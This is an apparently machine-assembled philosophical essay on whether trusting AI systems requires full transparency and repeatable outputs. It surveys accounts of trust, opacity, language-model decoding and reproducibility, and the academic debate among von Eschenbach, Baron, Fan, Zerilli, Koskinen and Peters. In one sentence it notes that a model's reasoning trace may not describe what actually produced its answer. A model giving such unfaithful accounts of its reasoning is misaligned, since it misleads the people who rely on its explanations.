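# Whether trusting AI systems requires full transparency and repeatable outputs

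## The claim and the terms it uses

Philosophers, computer scientists and regulators disagree about what people need before they have good reason to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Two requirements recur in the dispute. Transparency requires that outsiders be able to inspect how the system works, and repeatability requires that the system always give the same output for the same input. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually fail both. Their makers keep much of the training material private, and the same question asked twice often gets different answers. If either requirement is correct, nobody has good reason to trust these models in their current form, however well they perform.

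Stated exactly, the claim consists of two conditionals:

- The transparency condition: if trust in an AI system is warranted, the system is fully transparent.
- The repeatability condition: if trust in an AI system is warranted, its outputs are repeatable.

"Warranted" has more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which goes to someone who deserves it. A patient who has excellent evidence for trusting a doctor who is in fact a fraud has justified trust that is not well-grounded. The two conditionals concern justified trust. "Fully transparent" means that people have access to everything that determines an output, from the training data to the settings of the software that delivers the answer.

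### What "necessary" means

Both conditionals state a necessary condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains the idea with a locked front door. If I opened it without force, I used the key. On the textbook account, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, and it is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not q, then not p." In the door example, the contrapositive is that if I didn't use the key, I didn't open the door without force. The transparency condition therefore means that trust in a less than fully transparent system is never warranted, and one case of warranted trust in such a system refutes it. A defender can reply that the trust in that case lacked good reasons, but must support this with something other than the system's opacity, because the dispute is about whether opacity undermines those reasons.

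Showing that a condition is not sufficient does not show that it is unnecessary. A company could publish everything about a model that gives dangerous medical advice, and a broken calculator can return the same wrong sum every time. These cases show that neither transparency nor repeatability is enough for warranted trust, but trust could still require both. The cases are indirectly relevant because people who demand transparency usually want it for another purpose, such as foreseeing errors. If disclosure rarely helps them do that, they have less reason to demand it, although this does not refute the claim that trust requires transparency.

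The textbook account of necessary conditions is too permissive in that it makes every truth a necessary condition of every other truth. On that account, "if elephants have four legs, the sun is made of gas" is true. People who say that trust requires transparency and repeatable outputs mean something stronger. Suppose that only careful engineers built reliable systems, and that they also happened to document everything. Every system worth trusting would then be transparent, and good documentation would be evidence of quality, but the careful work would be what made the system reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes a reason for thinking that something is so from a reason why it is so. The two conditions need a link of the second kind, in which opacity or variation itself removes the good reasons for trusting a system.

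Because the transparency condition includes the word "fully", a counterexample to it would show only that warranted trust doesn't need full transparency. Such trust could still need some transparency, or a great deal of it for certain purposes.

### Reliance and trust

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which still shapes the philosophy of trust, distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting people means relying on their good will. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there and count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They still rely on the people around them but no longer trust them. Broken trust can also leave people feeling betrayed rather than just disappointed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed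 but would have had no reason to feel betrayed. On Baier's first approximation, people trust someone when they accept that the person could harm them through ill will or indifference but do not expect it.

Philosophers have since raised two objections to the good-will account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some theorists add no further condition to reliance and treat trust as the judgement that relying on someone carries little risk.

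The two conditionals have substance only under some definitions of trust. If a language model has no good will toward anyone, then on Baier's account nobody can trust it in the full sense, so such trust is never warranted. Both conditionals are then true simply because their "if" part never holds, and so is any other conditional that begins "If trust in an AI system is warranted". A substantive dispute needs a weaker definition of trust, namely reliance that leaves a person vulnerable.

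Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose an account of trust in AI in which the user faces a risk and trusts in order to anticipate what the system will do. They add that such trust always attaches to a "contract", an explicit or implicit statement of what the system should do and in what context. For example, a model may classify medical samples well only when they resemble its training data, so trust in its work on familiar samples does not extend to unusual ones. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, makes a related distinction between interpersonal trust and social trust, which concerns reliability and predictability, and warns that corporations will exploit people's tendency to confuse the two. On this view, Baier's richer kind of trust still applies, but to the people who build and run the system.

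### Three questions about trust

Even with a minimal definition, the word "trust" conflates three questions: what makes people trust a system, what gives them good reason to, and what makes it legitimate to use it on others. All three arise when a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants.

What makes people trust the scores is a psychological question. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) cites experiments in which people trusted a decision more when it came with a plausible explanation. But a plausible explanation can be false, so the fact that explanations increase trust is not evidence that the trust is warranted.

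Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways the loan officer could have good reasons to trust the system. The officer might follow its reasoning and find that it resembles sound lending practice, which they call intrinsic trust. Or the officer might compare its past scores with what borrowers later did, which they call extrinsic trust. They also give an example of what an explanation can add. A model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time looks useless, but an explanation might reveal that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about the rest. An officer who knows this can trust the model on that one group, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. Test results broken down by group would reveal the same pattern, though, so the example doesn't quite show that anyone must look inside the model.

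Legitimacy concerns the applicant, who did not choose the system and bears the consequences of its mistakes. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that power over people must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Vaassen makes a more personal argument that even if a scoring system is reliable and fair, an applicant who cannot find out what counts toward her score cannot plan to improve it, and so loses some control over her life. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that accurate outcomes look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system acted. This last point is again partly psychological, because it concerns whether people recognise power as rightful, whereas Lazar's requirement concerns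 what they must be able to establish. In either form, the officer's good reasons for relying on the scores do not determine what the bank owes the applicant.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to someone when its workings are hidden from that person. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article on machine learning, and Vaassen uses the same division. The simplest is secrecy, as when a lender doesn't disclose how it scores people. The second is lack of expertise. A patient may learn nothing from her own X-ray, though a radiologist could read it in a minute. The third is complexity. Someone in a helicopter can see every car in a traffic jam and know how cars work, but still can't trace the thousands of small reactions between drivers that caused it.

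Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or a good interpreter helps with lack of expertise, but none of these does much about complexity. Full transparency, in the sense of access, therefore removes only the first obstacle. Many writers use "transparency" to mean something else. Vaassen, for example, calls a system transparent to a person to the extent that the person can grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Transparency in this sense comes in degrees and varies from person to person. It also doesn't require full access. Anyone can learn that turning a knob raises the volume without knowing the circuit behind it. Access and understanding are best treated separately, because a person can have either without much of the other.

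### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into probabilities for the next token. In training, software runs the model over a vast collection of text, the training data. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later rounds of training use human ratings or tasks with checkable answers to adjust the weights toward useful replies. The finished model contains no separate copy of the training text. Any influence the text still has, including the model's ability to recite some passages, lies in the weights.

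When a user sends a question, the software combines it with any standing instructions from the company, which the user often cannot see, to form the prompt. The model uses the prompt and its weights to compute a probability for each token that could come next. In a hypothetical example, "Canberra" might get 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07 after "The capital of Australia is", with the remaining 0.03 spread over all other tokens.

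Decoding is the step that picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "Sydney" would come up in about seven runs out of a hundred. A setting known as the temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ each probability is in effect squared and rescaled, and the chance of "Sydney" falls to about 0.6 per cent. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Since each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, a different choice early in the answer can change the rest of it.

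Many recent models first generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that sets out steps toward the answer. They generate the trace token by token, just as they generate the answer, and the answer builds on it. But the trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the answer.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites earlier measurements showing that the outputs of hosted models vary from run to run even under settings that should prevent this, such as greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. The causes include rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests.

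### Repeating an output and replicating a finding

"Repeatable" can mean several things. The strictest sense is bitwise determinism, in which the same input always yields exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility requires only that the frequencies of the different outputs stay the same, just as rolls of a die vary but about one in six is a six. Semantic stability requires that the answers agree in meaning or decision, whatever their wording.

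Engineers have begun to write such grades into their designs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents that use software tools, describes reproducibility as a "trust primitive" and lets a developer commit to full, statistical or no reproducibility. The statistical grade requires a rerun to reach a minimum character-matching score against the original, set at 0.98 for agents that write code but only 0.10 for agents that write prose. The prose threshold is hard to accept as a test, because the same paper reports a mean score of 0.114 between models from different providers. The paper describes that score as well below the threshold, but it is slightly above, so an average output from another provider's model would pass. Counting matching characters is evidently a poor way to judge whether two pieces of prose agree.

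Scientists use "reproducible" in another sense. In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD, Gundersen calls an experiment reproducible if outside researchers can redo it from the first team's shared documentation and reach the same conclusions. He calls merely doing the same thing again repeatability. He distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility, using the example of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. A study is outcome reproducible if the rerun puts every picture in the same class. It is analysis reproducible if some classes change but the same analysis still supports the same conclusion, such as that one algorithm beats another. It is inferentially reproducible if a different analysis leads to the same conclusion.

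Identical output is the narrowest of these achievements. Gundersen points out that if the same code and data give the same result on a second computer, researchers have learned only that the result carries over to another computer. A finding that holds with new code and new data deserves more confidence, though nobody should expect identical outputs in that case. A study can therefore fail to replicate even if its model is bitwise deterministic, and several laboratories can confirm the error rate of a model that never words an answer the same way twice. Evidence about the reproducibility of AI research does not bear directly on the repeatability condition, which concerns single outputs.

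### Who holds which view

Von Eschenbach (2021) explicitly defends the transparency condition in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*. He calls transparency a necessary condition for trust, although he thinks that improving the wider system of people and institutions around an AI is the more fruitful way to establish trust. Vaassen requires only enough transparency for affected people to see what they can do about a decision. Among the critics Vaassen discusses, Zerilli and colleagues object that people rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work, and London objects that common medical treatments often work through mechanisms that nobody fully understands. Jacovi and colleagues also think trust can be warranted without knowledge of an AI's internal workings, because extrinsic trust rests on behaviour.

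Dunham's Determinism Thesis is one statement of the repeatability condition. Engineers more often praise determinism for what it makes possible. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that produces bit-for-bit identical outputs for the same request, so a checker can rerun the request and compare the bytes. A match indicates that the operator ran the promised computation, though the answer may still be poor. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that trust requires determinism.

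Others reject the requirement of repeatable outputs outright. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls bitwise determinism "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the kind of reproducibility that matters for safety, arguing that a single stable answer from greedy decoding can hide a sizeable probability of unsafe answers. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* holds that a controlled process can tolerate variation in the model inside it, provided that the variation does not affect the process's authoritative states.

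## The argument that opaque systems cannot be trusted

Warren von Eschenbach, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, makes a detailed case for the transparency condition in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*. He focuses on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which is also how companies build language models. He accepts that these networks often predict better than people do, but argues that good prediction doesn't by itself make trust appropriate.

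His argument has three premises, in which B is a person or a system and X is a task:

1. Trust in B to do X is fitting only if one has good reason to believe that B is competent at X and would act on one's behalf in doing it.
2. One has good reason to believe that B would act on one's behalf only if one has some insight into how and why B does X.
3. People have no such insight into deep networks.
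4. Therefore, trust in deep networks is not fitting.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Von Eschenbach defines "trustworthy" by the truster's reasons rather than the other party's character, so "fitting" is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "justified".

### Competence and acting on someone's behalf

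Von Eschenbach follows Baier in separating trust from mere reliance, so he requires that the trusted party be competent and also that it would act on the truster's behalf. This includes acting consistently with the truster's values, or at least not against them.

In his main example, a client who cares strongly about climate change gives a broker money to invest. The broker knows about the client's convictions but invests the money in fossil fuel companies and coal power plants, and earns him a good return. He may feel betrayed even though she was competent and stole nothing.

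An AI system's good performance likewise doesn't establish that it meets the second requirement. Researchers trained a network called Deep Patient on twelve years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted later illnesses, including diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer, better than simpler algorithms or people did, but the researchers couldn't tell how it arrived at its predictions. In von Eschenbach's view, a patient then has evidence that the system is competent, but not that it works in a way consistent with the patient's interests.

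Someone who thinks reliability is enough could answer that trust doesn't need a separate requirement about acting on the client's behalf. If the task was to earn a return without investing in fossil fuels, the broker failed at it. This answer works for any value the client thought to write into the task. But people can't list everything they care about in advance, and they often trust an adviser so that they don't have to. The second requirement covers the values they leave out, which is a good reason to keep it in premise 1.

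### Whether an AI can act on anyone's behalf

Premise 1 applies to AI only if an AI system can act on someone's behalf. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that people cannot properly trust AI in the way they trust one another. It draws on Baier's account of good will and on Russell Hardin, who thought that trusting someone requires believing that their interests encapsulate your own. An AI system meets neither account's conditions for trust, because it has no motive to serve patients. Mark Ryan, whose paper Pedeferri (2021) summarises, concludes that people should stop talking about "trustworthy AI", because AI isn't the kind of thing that can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep Trusting* lists the philosopher Thomas Metzinger among those who have voiced similar concerns.

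If these critics are right, trust in deep networks is inappropriate whether or not the networks are opaque. A diagnostic network would lack good will even if engineers could follow its every step.

Von Eschenbach thinks it is too simple to rule out trust in AI because it isn't a person. He points out that the line between artifacts and persons is becoming less clear, and that people are increasingly vulnerable to AI in ethically significant ways. The second point is more persuasive, partly because, as *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) observes, accounts that restrict trust to agents also curtail people's ability to distrust things that aren't agents. A prisoner who suspects that a parole algorithm is stacked against him is worried about more than a malfunction, but if only agents can be distrusted, he has to direct his complaint at somebody other than the algorithm.

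One could also interpret "on one's behalf" without reference to motives. The philosophers Simion and Kelp derive an AI system's obligations from its function, according to *Trustworthy AI*, a commentary on their work. *Trustworthy AI* objects that some systems reliably fulfil functions that run against the interests of the person who would trust them. An investment app that steers customers toward the funds that pay its owner the highest commission would be an example. The commentary proposes starting instead from the social practices in which AI systems take part.

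A motive-free reading therefore has to require that the system work in line with the user's interests. An AI can meet or fail that requirement, so Premise 1 applies to AI to some extent. But it is much less obvious that anyone must look inside the system to find out what it does and whom it serves. For example, a customer of the investment app would learn more about whose interests it serves from the commission agreement than from the model's weights.

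People who reject even this reading can still rely on AI. Reliance also needs good reasons when mistakes have serious consequences, but those reasons concern competence, which premise 2 is not about. People who only rely on a machine cannot accuse it of betraying them, though they can still accuse the company that sold it.

### Whether good reasons require insight

In defending premise 2, von Eschenbach writes that one can't "be sure" that others will act on one's behalf without knowing how they intend to carry out the task or how they typically do. But premise 1 requires only good reason, which is less than being sure. Knowing how someone typically carries out a task is also weaker than what premise 2 needs, because an observer can learn this from past conduct without access to the person's thinking.

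The broker example has the same problem. The client could discover the coal investments by reading a list of his holdings. The list would show how the broker earned the return but not how she reached her decisions. "How" can mean either the means someone uses or the process of choosing them, and the example shows only that the client needs to know the means.

The "why" is harder to do without. Suppose two brokers had identical holdings last year and both avoided coal, one because the client objects to it and the other because it was a bad investment. When coal recovers, the second broker will buy it, and only someone who knew her reasons could have predicted this. Probably the best argument for premise 2 is that reasons help people predict conduct in circumstances the record doesn't cover. A longer record that included a good year for coal would also have revealed the difference between the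 brokers. Knowing the reasons is therefore an advantage only where the record has gaps, but every record has some, and it is hard to know beforehand which ones matter.

"Why" is ambiguous too. *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. The paper defends justifiability as a goal for algorithms, which it distinguishes from explanations constructed after the fact. For example, a bank might justify refusing a loan on the grounds that the applicant's debts far exceed her income, even if nobody knows which facts about her produced the software's answer. That may settle whether this refusal was correct, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the next refusal will depend on anything relevant. To know that, it would want the equivalent of the broker's motives.

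Von Eschenbach's own court example shows how much people can learn about a system without seeing inside it. Several courts and probation offices have used COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get higher risk scores after ProPublica controlled for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. Von Eschenbach argues that a tool can predict reliably in some cases and still not deserve trust, because the justice system is also committed to equality before the law.

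Von Eschenbach says that people identified the bias once they understood the algorithm. But ProPublica's finding came from comparing the scores with what defendants went on to do, which an outsider can do without seeing the formula. If the finding is right, people had evidence that the tool was not serving the public's interests while its workings were still secret. Von Eschenbach also notes that later analyses questioned the conclusion about racial bias and raised other serious concerns that remain hidden because the tool is secret. The case therefore supports disclosure, but it is evidence against the claim that people must understand a system's workings to tell whose interests it serves.

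### The 2025 exchange

Several philosophers discussed this issue in the journal *Philosophy and Technology* in 2025. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI don't require explainability, which is people's ability to understand why a system gives its outputs. He grants that some other kinds of trust plausibly do require it, but argues that they aren't appropriate for AI.

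Baron accepts something like premise 2 for trust between people. In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Philosopher's Zone, he gives the example of asking someone to look after a cat. If trusting the sitter includes believing that she will act out of good will or moral commitment, then it requires understanding why she acts as she does. The same would hold for an AI, he says, but current systems don't have the kind of mind that could feel good will toward anyone. He therefore disagrees with von Eschenbach mainly about premise 1, which he thinks demands a kind of trust that nobody should have in a machine.

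The interview also covers two more moderate kinds of trust. The first is an unquestioning attitude, in which someone relies on a thing and stops asking whether they should. The second is discretionary authority, in which someone hands over decisions that would normally be theirs, as with a power of attorney. That person expects the system to do its job and thinks it ought to, much as a driver does with a car under warranty. If the car breaks down, the manufacturer, rather than the car, may have wronged the driver.

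Baron first argues that people can reasonably rely on a system without being able to explain it. A diagnostic system is accurate if patients have the diseases it diagnoses, and researchers can measure this in different countries without examining how the system works. He then imagines someone who finds an alien device and discovers over time that its recipes suit their tastes very well. Relying on the device seems perfectly reasonable, even if explaining it were impossible in principle. An explanation would make reliance easier, but isn't strictly required. Baron thinks the same evidence of good performance can support an unquestioning attitude. He adds that people sometimes adopt this attitude for practical reasons, because constant doubt would make the system harder to use.

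But the recipe device is a very favourable case, because its owner tastes every dish and a mistake spoils one dinner. A parole board that relies on risk scores learns what released prisoners go on to do, but never finds out what the others would have done if released. The owner of the recipe device also cares about more than taste. If the recipes contained something that caused illness after twenty years, the record of enjoyable dinners would look the same, and the owner would be in the position of the broker's client before he saw the list of holdings. The owner could have the food tested for poisons, but would have to think of doing so first.

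The two moderate kinds of trust make this worse. A good record supports further reliance only while the system and its circumstances stay much the same, and people who have stopped asking questions are less likely to notice a change. Convenience gives them a reason to stop checking, but no evidence that the system still works. Discretionary authority, such as a power of attorney, matters most when something unforeseen happens, which is also when past performance is least informative. Baron's position therefore depends heavily on how much the record covers, though none of this shows that explainability is necessary.

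Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron thinks that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good evidence from past cases, while Fan thinks that opacity disqualifies such systems as objects of trust. Robertson concludes that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. He thus defends Baron against Fan, but leaves open whether any particular AI system has the record that Baron's argument requires.

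Fan's title refers to trustworthiness, and Baron's to trust. People can trust something that isn't trustworthy, as in the case of the fraudulent doctor. Anyone who treats opacity as a defect in the system itself has to explain what, besides its opacity, is wrong with a system that works well, serves its users and would continue to do so. One possible answer is that it might fail in new conditions. That is a good reason for caution, but the worry is about limited evidence, and more varied testing would reduce it.

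A better answer might start from the people affected by the system's decisions. Cheon (2025) claims that explicability supports warranted trust among people who receive algorithmic decisions. A rejected loan applicant sees only her own decision, while the bank sees thousands. If the bank published its error rates, she would learn how often the system is wrong, but not whether it was wrong about her. Baron makes a similar concession about government. If an agency tells someone that she owes a large debt and can say only that an AI calculated it, she has no basis for challenging it. This supports explaining the decision to her, but the explanation bears on whether the decision is legitimate, not on whether the agency has good reason to rely on the system.

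In a separate article in the same journal, Thomas Mitchell argues that opacity should not entirely prevent people from trusting AI. He describes modern systems as so complex that people can neither reliably predict what they will do nor easily examine it afterwards. He calls his conclusion modest because it leaves objections other than opacity in place. If he is right, the transparency condition still fails, because it implies that opacity alone rules out trust. His claim about prediction needs qualifying, since people may be unable to predict a system's individual answers and still know that about 95 in 100 will be right. If they couldn't predict even that, they would have no inductive basis for trusting the system.

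Others had made bolder claims before this exchange. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, holds that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interaction with the black box is both. The claim that interaction is sufficient looks too strong, since a client could deal with the broker for years and see only excellent returns. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, examines four papers that deny any need for explanations and concludes that responsible AI may still require them. He could be right even if Baron is right about trust, because responsible use involves more than having good reasons to rely on a system.

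### What a partial explanation provides

Von Eschenbach himself qualifies premise 3. He reviews explainable AI, a family of methods that try to make networks understandable, often by building a simpler model that approximates the original. Another method produces a heatmap highlighting the parts of an input that contributed most to the result. If the highlighted parts of a photograph form something recognisable, such as an animal's head, the viewer learns something about why the network classified it as it did, so people have some insight into some outputs.

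He doubts that this helps much. An approximation may misrepresent the network, and a user who finds it convincing may have reason to trust only the approximation. Many explanations are also too difficult for non-specialists. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adds that explanations don't solve the problem unless people already trust both the system and its explanations. This could lead to a regress, because if every source of insight needed another to support it, nobody could ever have good reason to trust anything. At some point people have to check an explanation against what the system does, which means relying on behavioural evidence again.

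Von Eschenbach's 2021 paper is mostly about networks that output a score or a label. Language models also give reasons in ordinary sentences when asked. If those reasons accurately described how the model reached its answers, premise 3 would be false of many individual answers. If they didn't, they could make people think they understood the model when they did not.

### From some insight to full transparency

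Suppose that all three premises are true. They would still not establish that trust requires full transparency. Let $W$ stand for warranted trust in a system, $I$ for some insight into how and why it works, and $F$ for full transparency. Premises 1 and 2 together give

$$W \rightarrow I$$

whereas the transparency condition is

$$W \rightarrow F$$

Getting from the first to the second requires the further premise $I \rightarrow F$, that nobody can have any insight without access to everything that determines an output. This is false, as the volume knob example showed. Von Eschenbach himself mentions drivers, who know why they must fill the tank but may have no idea how an engine works.

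The word "transparent" makes the gap easy to miss. Von Eschenbach first says that good reason to trust requires "some understanding or insight", and in the next sentence that the other party's actions or intentions would have to be transparent. In the abstract, transparency is "a necessary condition for trust". Each step is reasonable if "transparent" just means that people have this insight. But a reader who takes it to mean open weights and published training data will read a much stronger claim than the argument supports.

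He rejects the larger claim himself. He argues that complete knowledge of a friend's brain wouldn't by itself show that the friend is trustworthy, and that complete knowledge of a network's inner processes wouldn't be enough for trust either. People want to know the principles or motives behind a decision, not the mechanism that produced it. For this, he says, they need only "local interpretability", the reasons for a specific decision, rather than "global interpretability", an understanding of the whole system's logic. A patient can trust a doctor without years of medical study if the doctor's decision makes sense as competent and in the patient's interest.

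Partial disclosure is easy to abuse, and someone could still defend full transparency on that ground. The broker might show her client only the wind farms. If the party under suspicion chooses what to reveal, a partial view is weak evidence and may be worse than none. But the client needs only the complete list of holdings and some assurance that it is complete, which an independent accountant could give him. The risk of selective disclosure is a good argument for complete information about whatever matters to the decision, and for having someone independent check it, but it doesn't show that every user must see everything before trust is warranted.

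### Trusting the people around the system

Von Eschenbach's conclusion is milder than his abstract suggests. He allows that people can sometimes be justified in accepting a black-box AI's output, and he looks for the justification in what he calls the socio-technical system, which includes the AI and the people and organisations that build, run and check it. In his example of cancer diagnosis, the network may remain opaque to the patient, who trusts the doctor's expertise and concern for the patient. The doctor trusts a technician, who "presumably" can understand the explanations that accompany the AI's output.

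He says that in such cases the patient is, strictly speaking, trusting the expert and not the AI. The same goes for what he calls social vetting, in which a group of experts tests a device and vouches for it. A person could accept the group's recommendation and still be sceptical of the device. He therefore urges companies and institutions to earn trust themselves, and recommends ethics-based audits alongside continued work on explanations.

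This also lets von Eschenbach answer the philosopher Scott Robbins, who argued that only morally significant decisions need explaining, and that decisions that need explaining should not be left to AI. Von Eschenbach replies that people can still use AI for high-stakes decisions if it isn't the only decision-maker. That is reasonable if the doctor could notice a bad recommendation and overrule it, but less convincing if she can't independently judge the network's output and simply passes it on.

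The "presumably" in the cancer example also raises a problem, because von Eschenbach says earlier in the paper that a deep network may never be transparent to anyone, including experts. If the technician can't understand the network either, nobody in the chain has the insight that premise 2 requires, and the patient's confidence must rest on something else, such as the system's test results. Von Eschenbach could insist that at least one person in the chain understand why the network gives its answers, but that would rule out many deep networks, however good the institutions around them were. Or he could let the experts rely on test results, in which case he and Baron would agree about when to use an opaque system and disagree mainly about whether to call it trust.

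## The comparison with human experts

A patient can no more see inside a radiologist's head than inside a deep network. The radiologist's colleagues can't either, and she herself has only a partial view. Critics of the transparency condition build a reductio on this, an argument that refutes a claim by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it:

1. If warranted trust requires full transparency, nobody has good reason to trust a human expert whose mind is opaque.
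2. All human experts have opaque minds.
3. People have good reason to trust some human experts.
4. Therefore, warranted trust does not require full transparency.

Few people would give up premise 3, and premise 2 has experimental support. In studies of "choice blindness", Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to present the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. The result shows that people can be wrong about their own reasons without realizing it, although picking a face is not expert work.

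Premise 1 is easier to attack. The transparency condition is about AI systems, so someone could accept it and exempt people. But they would then have to name a difference between people and AI that makes opacity matter only for AI.

### The double-standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) doubt that human decisions are more transparent than algorithmic ones. They argue that regulators demand explanations from algorithms that nobody demands from people. A loan officer's first impression of an applicant's clothes can influence the decision without appearing in the file. Judges give written reasons, but a judge may decide which outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts also rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Yet in 2018 a UK House of Lords committee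 proposed delaying some uses of deep networks until the networks could produce thorough explanations.

Zerilli and colleagues think such proposals aim at the wrong level of explanation. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can explain behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and goals. Saying that Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house is less complete than cataloguing her brain states, but much more useful. Zerilli and colleagues want AI systems to give explanations at a similar level. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10 per cent or less of her driving had been at night. Engineers can often work this out by querying the system, without examining its internal workings.

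The driver learns what would have changed her premium whether or not the software believes anything. So it matters less than it might seem that many philosophers, as Vaassen points out, deny that current AI has beliefs or goals to describe.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs the argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If judges and algorithms are equally hard to understand, it could be reasonable to ask for more transparency from both. It may also be easier to get it from the algorithm, because engineers can rerun it on the same defendant with one detail changed, whereas nobody can make a judge forget a case and hear it again. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision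 making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

Hill's version, though, makes a stronger claim than Zerilli and colleagues do elsewhere in their paper. They support a legal right to an explanation and object mainly to demands for more detail than practical reasoning needs. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides, but they would accept a stricter one for machines that became far more accurate and fair than people.

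The double standard may feel natural because people mistakenly believe they understand how other humans decide, as Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest in work that Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society. This is a reason to distrust the intuition that human experts are more transparent, but there could still be other good grounds for the double standard.

The reductio withstands most of these objections because it assumes less than the double-standard argument. It would still hold even if humans were much more transparent than deep networks, as long as they weren't fully transparent.

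### Who can answer for a classification

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, proposes a difference that might justify treating human experts and AI systems differently. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which many philosophers of science accept. On this view, scientists work in teams whose members cannot check everything their colleagues do, and often lack the expertise to try. They have to trust one another to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable value judgements, such as which kind of error to risk. Koskinen uses "trust" in a sense close to Baier's, in which only a responsible agent can betray it.

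Scientists can rely on instruments they don't understand as long as somebody else does. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers. Koskinen argues that AI removes this basis for trust. She uses Paul Humphreys's notion of essential epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to people if, given their nature, they cannot know everything relevant to how it reaches its results. Many AI systems are opaque in this way even to their developers. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for the value-laden choices involved when a classifier sorts a large set of images.

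In the first of two replies, *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) argues against Koskinen from her own concession that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves. Koskinen says that no accountable agent can fully grasp how the instrument works. Peters replaces "instrument" with "individual researcher", and the resulting sentence implies that nobody, including the researcher, can take full responsibility for a researcher's work. He concludes that responsibility must require something weaker, and proposes that people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably.

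Peters supports this with the example of a three-year-old's parents, who often don't know why the child acts as he does but are still liable for the damage he causes. The example doesn't show enough, because making the parents pay for the damage gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in her 2024 response. She accepted that developers have moral, and in some cases legal, responsibility for their tools, but denied that they can take informed epistemic responsibility for them.

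She also made her requirement more exact, saying that somebody must be able, on request, to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that if this means an accurate account of every relevant internal process, scientists can't provide it for their own judgements, and that if it means anything less, opacity is no longer the problem.

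Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a patient's brain scans. She defends it by saying that the scans show amyloid plaques in a particular region, that she trained to rigorous standards on thousands of scans of Alzheimer's patients, and that all her previous classifications were highly accurate. Peters thinks these are strong reasons, and that an opaque model could in principle come with similar ones. Software can highlight the features that mattered most to its output, and developers can report its training and accuracy.

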